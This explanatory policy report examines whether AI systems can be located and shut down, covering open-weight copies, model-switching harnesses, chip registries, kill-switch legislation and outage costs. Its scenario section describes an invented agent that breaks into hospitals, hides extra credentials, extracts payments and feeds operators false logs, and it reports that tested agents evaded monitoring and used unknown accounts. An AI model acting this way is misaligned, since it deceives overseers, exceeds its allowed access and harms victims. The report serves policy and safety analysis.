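Some customers, such as banks or government agencies, pay to run a closed model on machines under their own control. Colgan and colleagues described a firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented colocation space, where the developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. The developer could give a regulator the firm's name, but only the firm could say where the machines are, and it might not know exactly. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security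 advised organizations to inventory their AI models, which suggests that many haven't done so.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it no longer has a full list of the machines running the model. Moonshot's license lets anyone use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, companies that sell access to it and have revenue of more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot should know the big hosts. Other hosts advertise their services. When the weights of the earlier K3 came out in July, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A regulator could identify those seven in an afternoon, but a company or hobbyist who runs the model privately has no reason to announce it.

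Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies of a model exist. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. Many of those downloads were probably automated systems fetching the same files again, while a single download can be copied a hundred times inside one company. The number of copies could therefore be higher or lower than the download count.

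Most people who have K3's weights can't run them, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. So with the largest models, at least, an official might do better to look for suitable servers than for files. This works less well for smaller models, which are weaker but can run on far more machines. On Mozilla's chart of general ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one accelerator scored 40, 23 points below it.

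### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of general ability and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until the next release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

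Other methods give a larger gap. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a gap of about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and the released model solved 81 percent of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre.

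How much this gap matters to a court depends on why it wants the closed model gone. If the concern is what the model can do, then by these estimates, within three to ten months an open-weight model with similar abilities will be on machines that nobody can list. It may be there already if the closed model is not new. The gap matters much less if the concern is a fault peculiar to the closed model, because the open-weight model is a separate model with different training.

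### The agent that changes models

An agent might continue even if officials found and destroyed every server that held the model it had been using. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared an AI system to a stage play in an explanation to USA TODAY. The model is an actor, and the harness, the code that sends requests to the model, is the stage and the script. Just as a theater can replace an actor, a harness can switch to another model. If OpenAI's model stops responding, the harness can try Anthropic's, then one from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally a Chinese one. Nguyen said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that could be anywhere on the internet and often runs on several computers. On this view, the only guaranteed way to stop it would be to shut down the whole internet.

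The published tests support Nguyen's view that the parts are easy to exchange. On SWE Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, Moonshot AI ran both K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and K3 scored 42 to Opus's 40. A small harness can also be enough. On another programming test, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately very simple.

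Changing models in the middle of a task is less reliable. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output "may become highly unstable" if a user switches an ongoing session to it from another model, because K3 relies on a full record of its own earlier reasoning. An agent could start a new session from its saved notes, but it would lose some information. Thirty lines of code are enough for the loop that sends text to a model and acts on the reply, but a working agent also needs passwords, stored files and usually a way to pay for what it uses, all of which investigators can trace.

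The agent also needs a capable model to call. Its harness can run on almost any computer, but a model like K3.1 Pro needs one of the setups in the first table. Commercial providers require an account, which they can close. If the agent depends on them, officials would need a list of the providers it might use, which is much shorter than a list of all the computers where its harness might be running. Closing accounts won't work if the agent can use an open-weight model on a private server. If the harness is on the same server, shutting down the internet might not stop the agent either, though it would have little to act on.

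Nguyen also argued that a model without a harness has no personality and so can't be rogue. That seems too strong, since training gives a model tendencies that it brings to any harness. If an agent's harmful behavior comes from the original model's tendencies, a replacement model may behave differently or refuse to continue. But if the behavior comes from the goals and instructions in the harness, any model that follows them can continue it.

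### Phones, vehicles, robots and satellites

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is true of AI as a whole, but a phone can't hold a leading model. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory has room for less than a hundredth of K3's file. The models that do run on phones typically have a few billion parameters, and three billion parameters stored at 4 bits each take up 1.5 gigabytes. These small models can transcribe speech or summarize a message without a connection, so they would keep working if every data center were destroyed. A laptop with 128 gigabytes can hold a model of around 200 billion parameters. But many AI apps contain no model and only pass questions to a data center.

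A self-driving car has to run its driving model on board because it can't wait for a distant server to respond, and it has to keep steering if it loses its connection in a tunnel. A robot may keep a small model on board for balance and movement and call a larger one elsewhere for planning. Destroying the distant servers might leave the robot able to walk but unable to plan. Manufacturers record serial numbers and governments register cars, so a list of vehicles could be nearly complete, but it might include millions of vehicles, most of which move around.

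Satellites are easy to list because governments license launches and radar stations track what is in orbit, but nobody can reach one to destroy it by hand. The AI hardware known to have operated in orbit by the end of 2025 was small. In May of that year, the Chinese company ADA Space and its partners launched 12 satellites that reportedly carried a model with 8 billion parameters. In November, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip, which ran Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google. Holding K3's file would take 20 such chips. Orbital data centers large enough to serve leading models were still only planned. No one on the ground can cut a satellite's power, because it makes its own electricity from sunlight. But its operator can send it commands by radio, and its answers reach users only through a communications link.

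### What chip registries and location checks could add

Large models need unusual hardware, so governments could keep a list of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed tracking high-end AI chips somewhat as states track the materials for nuclear weapons. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories, verify what happened to obsolete chips, and have chips report their location through their firmware, the basic software built into a device. This was meant to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but the same records would help someone looking for a model.

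One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply. A server at a known place sends a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location to a region, but to find the building, an official would need the registry's record of who bought the chip and where the buyer installed it.

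A registry would help most with licensed and open-weight models, because no developer can list the machines that run them. It would show who has enough hardware to run a large model, whether or not they admit to having the weights. Officials would still have to ask each owner what the chips are doing, or inspect them, since a server that runs K3.1 Pro may look the same in the records as one that forecasts the weather.

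It would also miss smuggled chips and older ones whose owners never install firmware that reports their location. Hendrycks and colleagues classed adding location reports to firmware as a well-defined technical task, but considered using export controls to track chips and verifying the disposal of old ones to be open-ended problems. Controls built into the chips themselves, including any means of disabling them remotely, could take years to design, according to The Indian Express (2026). A scheme limited to one manufacturer would miss chips made by others. vLLM's *Kimi K3* deployment guide covers AMD's accelerators and links to a version of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Any threshold would have to fall as people compressed models further, and below some point it would include ordinary gaming computers.

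Storing a model's weights doesn't require an accelerator. K3's weights fit on a single two-terabyte drive, which no chip registry would list, and the owner could keep the drive in a drawer until a suitable server became available.

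## Getting authority over machines that someone else owns

Someone who throws a computer out of a window usually owns it, but a regulator that has found every machine running an AI system probably owns none of them and has no general right to walk in and switch them off. It needs either the cooperation of a company that has that right or a law that lets it compel such a company to act.

In June 2026, the developer of two leading AI models obeyed a US government order and switched them off the day it was sent, which it could do because it controlled the service. Stopping an AI system is much harder without such a developer. In October, Colgan and colleagues concluded that if an AI system escaped control and had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly.

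### What each company can switch off

An airline's chatbot may depend on a developer, a deployer and a host. The network carrier that connects the host's building to the internet and the electric utility that powers the building also matter to anyone who wants to stop the chatbot by force.

A developer that serves its own model has the most precise control. It can close a single account, or refuse all requests for one model while leaving its other models running. But if it has licensed the weights to a customer who runs them privately, it can end the license and sue, but it may have no way to send a command to the customer's machines.

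The deployer can stop its own agent through the harness, which holds the agent's passwords and tasks. But when the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, 79 percent said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reported.

A hosting company's control over a machine depends on what it rents out. A cloud company owns the servers and can stop a customer's program remotely. In colocation, tenants usually own the servers and keep them in locked cages, while the building's operator supplies space, cooling and electricity. The operator can switch off the circuits that feed a cage, but it has no password for the machines inside.

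A carrier can stop passing traffic to a building, but large data centers normally buy connections from several carriers, and one remaining connection may be enough to keep the system online. A utility can usually cut power only to the whole site, including uninvolved tenants, and backup power would probably keep the site running.

All these companies have promised a service to their customers, which limits what they can do on their own initiative. An American utility generally needs a reason approved by its state regulator to cut off a customer's power, such as an unpaid bill or a dangerous electrical fault. AI developers give themselves more freedom. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service, and they exclude liability for any resulting losses, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. A developer with such terms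 faces little legal risk from its customers when it obeys a government order.

### The order that switched off Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government issued it under export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's statement, which Awesome Capital (2026) reproduced. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, the government feared that hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit security flaws in other computer systems.

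CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, and the order did not cover American users. But Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A billing address shows where a customer lives but not their citizenship, and one business account may serve thousands of employees. The company disabled both models for all customers and left its other Claude models running, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

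*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to check users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The June order affected all users because Anthropic's records had a gap, and officials could not count on the same effect again.

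The interruption was over by November 9 at the latest, when Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use.

The government wrote to one company, which controlled access to the models wherever they were running, so no official had to find or touch a machine. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quoted Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, on how simple a local shutdown can be: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer also warned that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch, because stopping a system costs them money and may help their competitors. The order removed Anthropic's choice about foreign users, but the company still had to carry out the order.

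Export controls are also an awkward tool for stopping a rogue AI. They restrict who may receive a technology, so an American company running an American model for American customers might not be exporting anything. According to Mondaq, Britain's Export Control Act 2002 could cover some AI systems, but it also would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home. American technology companies have sought a separate law with objective and transparent rules for using kill switches, which they hope would be less open to political pressure.

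### The ladder from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues considered what officials could do if nobody at the developer stopped the system. They ordered the options so that the least precise and most costly came last.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
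| 2 | Disconnect from the network or cancel passwords voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | The agent has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
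| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private companies and cannot miss a single connection |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first two rungs already look unreliable. Agents have shown signs in tests that they may be able to evade monitoring, and they have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

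Officials would need to cut the power only if the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues gave four ways those steps could fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to act. The system might use the developer's passwords and monitoring against the developer. People might fail to agree in time that they had lost control.

The four failures would be very unlikely to coincide by chance, but a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, or by sending them false data so that they believed nothing was wrong. The risks of these failures are therefore linked, like the risks to neighboring data centers in a war.

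Their example of a firm that runs a licensed model in rented colocation space is invented to show what such a failure might look like. The mid-sized firm has trained the model further for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, its agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more passwords for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs that show nothing unusual.

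The firm's monitoring fails because the logs are false. Canceling the agent's passwords doesn't work because nobody knows all of them. The developer can't shut down the model either, since the license only sets rules for what the firm may build and sell.

The colocation operator could probably stop this copy in minutes by switching off the firm's circuits, if someone told it which ones. But it would have to cut off a customer based on an outsider's claim, while the customer's own records showed no problem. The operator's lawyers might well advise it to wait for a court order. The firm could also switch off its own servers, but someone would first have to convince its managers that their logs were false.

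Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The system in their example puts hospitals at risk, but the danger is limited enough that officials would still have to follow ordinary law, and the courts are the most realistic way to compel a shutdown.

### How a court could order a shutdown

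A US federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without first hearing the other side, if given sworn evidence of immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and binds the people it names, their employees, and others who receive notice of it and knowingly help them.

Preparing the lawsuit could take longer than the judge's decision. Government lawyers have to find a law that entitles them to sue, show what the AI agent is doing, and name a company that can stop it. Prosecutors could instead ask for a warrant to seize servers used in a crime, but the warrant has to describe the place officers will search, and a suspicion that the system is somewhere in Virginia would not be enough.

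The US government has stopped software on other people's computers before. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut issued a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, malicious software that had infected a very large number of personal computers. The order let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running it. The owners did not have to do anything. The method worked because the infected computers regularly contacted known servers for instructions, which a rogue AI might not do.

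The law is less helpful for the last two rungs, disconnecting the network and cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues called the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both". Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of power in an emergency. Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing during a shortage, so using it to disconnect one customer would probably lead to a legal dispute.

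Even a valid order might not stop the system. Colgan and colleagues identified five failure modes, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at its site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They also acknowledged that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers before officials detect it and issue an order, as some agents seem able to do. A court ruling that takes two days might be fast enough for their invented firm if its agent stays on the leased machines, but much too slow for an agent that can move in an hour.

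### Which laws would reach the host

Colgan and colleagues criticized current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. An order to a developer does little good if the developer doesn't control the copy causing harm. The table shows whether each of the main measures would reach the company that controls the machines.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Would it reach the host? |
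|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, United States | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee in mid-September | Only if the host also sells access to the model and meets a revenue threshold |
| AI Emergency Button Act, United States | Fast-track attempt in the Senate failed September 16; House bill introduced September 24 | No, as its Senate sponsor described it |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, if the host ran a large computing cluster |
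| Article 14 of the AI Act, European Union | Enacted in 2024 | No, it concerns the system's provider and deployer |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, United Kingdom | Proposed as of July 2026 | Yes, an order could close the data center |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9917. According to a supporter's statement published by Lieu's office, no existing law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut those models down. The bill would require large companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users, or shut the model down completely.

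The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security issue emergency orders through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct would qualify, as would some events that had not yet hurt anyone, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

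The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained, the bill would not give the government direct access to servers or a universal switch. The company would have to act as soon as practicable and confirm that it had done so. Officials would then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

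Destroying the machines could violate an order under the bill, because the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, presumably so that investigators could study what had gone wrong. The order would end the running processes and the service, but the weights would remain, and someone would have to guard them.

A company that ignored an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A developer whose model earned more than that would lose less money by paying the maximum fine than by shutting the model down, although defying the order would also risk a lawsuit from the attorney general and serious damage to its reputation. If fines didn't work, the government would have to go to court, as Colgan and colleagues expected it would have to without the bill.

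The bill applies only to companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, offer that system to others, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting the revenue of affiliated companies. A cloud company that sells access to such a system could qualify, but carriers, utilities, and colocation operators that supply only space and electricity would not.

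The bill would therefore do little about the invented firm. The agent would cause a covered incident by hiding its actions and pursuing its own goals, but a mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be a covered company. The developer might well be covered but would have no control over the firm's copy. The secretary could narrow this gap, because the bill requires the secretary to update its definitions regularly and to consider how companies make weights available. For example, a rule might require developers to build a remote stop into the copies they license.

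Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said the AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Companies would decide when to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would therefore help if a developer wanted to stop its model but lacked the means, but not if the developer refused to stop it.

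Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on September 16 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, arguing that such a broad requirement could affect AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name.

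Another bill, the Frontier Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Suspending development would not by itself stop copies already in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find and control AI agents, including checks on who built them, which might help officials with the first two rungs of the ladder.

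By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On November 19, three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

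California came closer to a law that would reach hosts when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. If a customer bought enough computing to train such a model, the operator of a large computing cluster would also have had to be able to shut down the machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

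Even SB 1047 might not have covered the invented firm, because a customer who rented only the few servers needed to run a model would not have triggered the rule for hosts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

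Newsom has since moved toward shutdown powers. On November 18, 2026, two months after a September 18 executive order, California published recommendations that included authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on them starting in January. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objected that neither these recommendations nor the SAFE AI Act outline specified what evidence would justify a shutdown. Without that, an official with the legal power to order one might lose time deciding whether the situation met the conditions for using it.

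Article 14 of the AI Act, which the European Union has enacted, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The deployer has to assign competent people to oversee it. The article lets the deployer's staff stop the system they are using, but it gives officials no power to enter a data center.

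Other parts of the AI Act let authorities order a dangerous system withdrawn from the market. The Act also lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These orders apply to companies that supply or use the AI, not to those that only rent out space and electricity.

The proposed British amendment goes further and would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or of a data center running one, according to Mondaq. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. If the invented firm's servers were in Britain, officials could send an order to the building's operator without waiting for the developer or the firm to cooperate. They would still have to know which building held the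 servers, and closing all of it could cut off its other tenants.

### When the machines are in another country

Governments can sometimes stop machines abroad by giving orders to a company at home. When Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable, British customers lost access too, although the British government had not ordered it. Mondaq pointed out that hosting the models in Britain would not have protected these customers, because a developer can remotely shut down its service in a foreign data center. For a closed model that its developer controls, the company's location may matter more than where the servers are.

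Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a technology company subject to US jurisdiction may have to hand over data that it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. The law covers disclosure and doesn't authorize shutting anything down, but it shows that Congress can impose duties on a company that controls a machine, regardless of where the machine is.

Authority over a building does not extend to machines in other countries. Under the proposed amendment, a British minister could close a data center in London, but an American developer might keep serving British users from Virginia. To stop that, the minister would have to persuade the developer or the US government to act, or get British carriers to block the service.

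The EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases, and applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people inside it use what their systems produce. According to Mondaq, it is unclear how a withdrawal order would work against a system that runs elsewhere but does harm in Europe. The EU could fine the provider or exclude it from the European market, and a company with many European customers would probably take that seriously. A company with no European business or assets could ignore the order and keep its machines running.

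The options are weakest when both the company and the machines are abroad. If the invented firm were German and leased its servers in Frankfurt, an American court would usually have no power over either the firm or the building. US officials would need help from the German authorities, who would have to find a suitable power in their own law. Formal requests for evidence between governments often take months. Direct calls between officials are faster, but they depend on trust and do not create new legal powers.

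Open-weight models make authority over hosts more important. An American order would have little force against Moonshot AI in Beijing, and Moonshot could not recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that others have downloaded. If one of those copies caused harm from a colocation center in Ohio, officials would have to deal with the deployer or the building's operator. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the operator, and it would cover the deployer only if the deployer sold access to the model and earned enough from it. If the copy were in a country whose government refused to help, US officials would have no lawful way to reach the machine. They could still try to cut its connections to American networks, using the powers that Colgan and colleagues considered ill-suited or untested.

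## Counting what else stops when the machines stop

An official may have the authority to shut down an AI system and still leave it running, because too many people would suffer without it. A system is impossible to stop only if nothing anyone could do would end it, for example because copies are running where nobody can find them. People sometimes also use the phrase for a system that could be shut down, but that everyone entitled to do so would rather keep running. For example, an airline that has let its telephone staff go may say that it can't switch off its chatbot, meaning that passengers would have nobody to call.

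An unwilling company may change its mind if it sees new evidence, receives compensation or faces a court order, but none of these would help it find a missing copy. Hesitation can also make a shutdown impossible, since a system that spreads may get out of reach while the people in charge are still discussing the losses a shutdown would cause.

### How a system becomes costly to stop

The harm to others depends partly on the method. Switching off one model affects only its users, but cutting the power to a building also stops unrelated programs, as the strikes in the Gulf did. These might include the programs of a bank that keeps its payment records there.

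Even a precise shutdown can disrupt other services, because programs call other programs. A travel agency's booking software might send questions to the airline's chatbot, which sends them on to the developer's model. If the developer withdrew the model, the agency would lose part of its service, though it may never have heard of the developer.

People also lose the ability to do the work themselves. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and record in a diary each time they wanted to use one. Some participants postponed or abandoned tasks. An English teacher was nervous about how much longer it took to find materials. All ten said that using the models had held back their skills, and a software developer described being unable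 to catch a bug. One student would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week.

The four days also had benefits. Some participants found other people more helpful than a chatbot, and some felt their work was more their own. However, the researchers chose only ten people, all of whom relied heavily on AI, and six were students. The participants also knew they would have the models back after four days, so they could put work off, which a business facing an indefinite shutdown could not do.

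Dependence of this kind seems to have grown quickly. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an early study of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work. Less experienced programmers did somewhat better without ChatGPT. The study covered only a short period, and programmers at the time mostly used chatbots for advice. When Anthropic's Claude failed briefly in February 2026, a startup founder admitted to not having typed a line of code in two months, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The founder meant the 90 percent figure as a joke, and nobody had measured it.

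### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best estimates of the damage from a sudden loss of computers come from failures unrelated to AI. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached 8.5 million devices. That was under 1 percent of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*.

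*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses averaged $44 million per company, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost at $500 million. According to Neowin, Parametrix's chief executive thought worldwide losses could reach $15 billion. That would be nearly $1,800 for each of the 8.5 million affected devices, more than many of the computers were worth.

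The cost therefore depended much more on what the machines did than on their number. An airline that can't assign crews or check in passengers has to cancel flights, and the disruption continues after the computers are working again. Repairs also took days. More than 97 percent of the affected software was running again by July 24, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* notes that industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than those that used the cloud.

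Withdrawing an AI model would leave its customers' computers working, so the CrowdStrike figures may overstate the cost of losing a model for the same number of days. But they could understate the total cost, because CrowdStrike's customers got their machines back within a week or so, while a dangerous model might never return.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the AWS failure of October 19 and 20, 2025, to a blank entry in DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address of a named computer. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the entry for DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. The slower copy wrote an old address plan over a newer one, and the faster copy then deleted the old plan in a routine cleanup, which left the entry blank. Other programs could no longer find the database, and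 engineers had to correct the entry by hand.

They had done so by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. But AWS's own services also stored records in DynamoDB, including the system that assigns customers' programs to physical servers. That system had lost track of many servers, and when the database came back it tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that the attempts expired before finishing, and each failure created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

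Other failures followed. Automatic checks reported working equipment as faulty and took it out of use. Some callers to companies that ran their call centers on Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. For nearly three hours, AWS customers couldn't open a support case because a program that checked their accounts was returning wrong results. AWS said the main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. More than 80 percent of that time came after the original repair. Some customers' data systems were still unavailable the next morning.

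*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that the outage lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack and Snapchat. Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted over 17 million user reports covering 3,500 organizations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. These counts indicate how far the failure spread but not how much anyone lost, because a person who can't send a photograph on Snapchat may file a report as readily as a business that can't take orders.

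A loss of expertise may also have contributed to the delay. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, noted that AWS's summary didn't explain why the repair took so long. The newsletter cited a claim in The Register, a technology news site, that experienced staff had left and taken their knowledge of the systems with them.

Servers already running when the failure began stayed healthy throughout, which may be the most useful detail for an official trying to stop an AI system. A model on one of those servers might have kept working while call centers across the country could not answer their telephones. Broad disruption can do serious harm without stopping the intended program. The outage also suggests that no one could list in advance everything that would fail with a large data center, since even its owner met a problem it had no plan for.

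### When AI services go down

AI services fail often enough that a shutdown of a few hours would be familiar to most customers, but they have much less experience of losing a service for a month. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that the interface through which other programs call Claude was available 99.05 percent of the time over 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to about 20 hours of disruption. In September, the companies' own figures implied about 8 hours of disruption over 90 days for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website, Notebookcheck reported.

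On June 4, 2026, an AI tool that checks programmers' code for mistakes failed for 85 minutes. GitHub (2026), which runs the tool, counted about 36,800 failed requests, an average of 81.6 percent of all requests. Programmers were therefore requesting more than 500 checks a minute. That is heavy use, but a programmer could ask a colleague to check the code or try again later, so the count is weak evidence of how much harm the failure did.

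A larger disruption came on the morning of September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all had problems. Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a programming tool that uses several companies' models, also had trouble, which it blamed on the Claude and Grok failures.

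In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the companies' incident records that the three services' outages overlapped for 93 minutes. This may overstate how long customers had no service to switch to. OpenAI fixed a routing error after about 34 minutes and later recorded a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and not every user lost access. Grok was down longest, for 3 hours and 37 minutes.

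SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its Memphis data center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its machines. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic is one of them, but no company has confirmed that the Memphis failure caused Claude's problems. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that some people suggested users of Claude and Grok had then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed the routing error.

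No one has published an estimate of what that morning cost. The outage ended before lunchtime in California, and customers could wait because they had good reason to expect the services back. All these failures were accidents. In a deliberate shutdown, officials could perhaps exempt hospitals, or warn them first if the warning wouldn't also alert the system they wanted to stop. They would also have to keep the system off while customers asked for it back.

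### Why companies may hesitate

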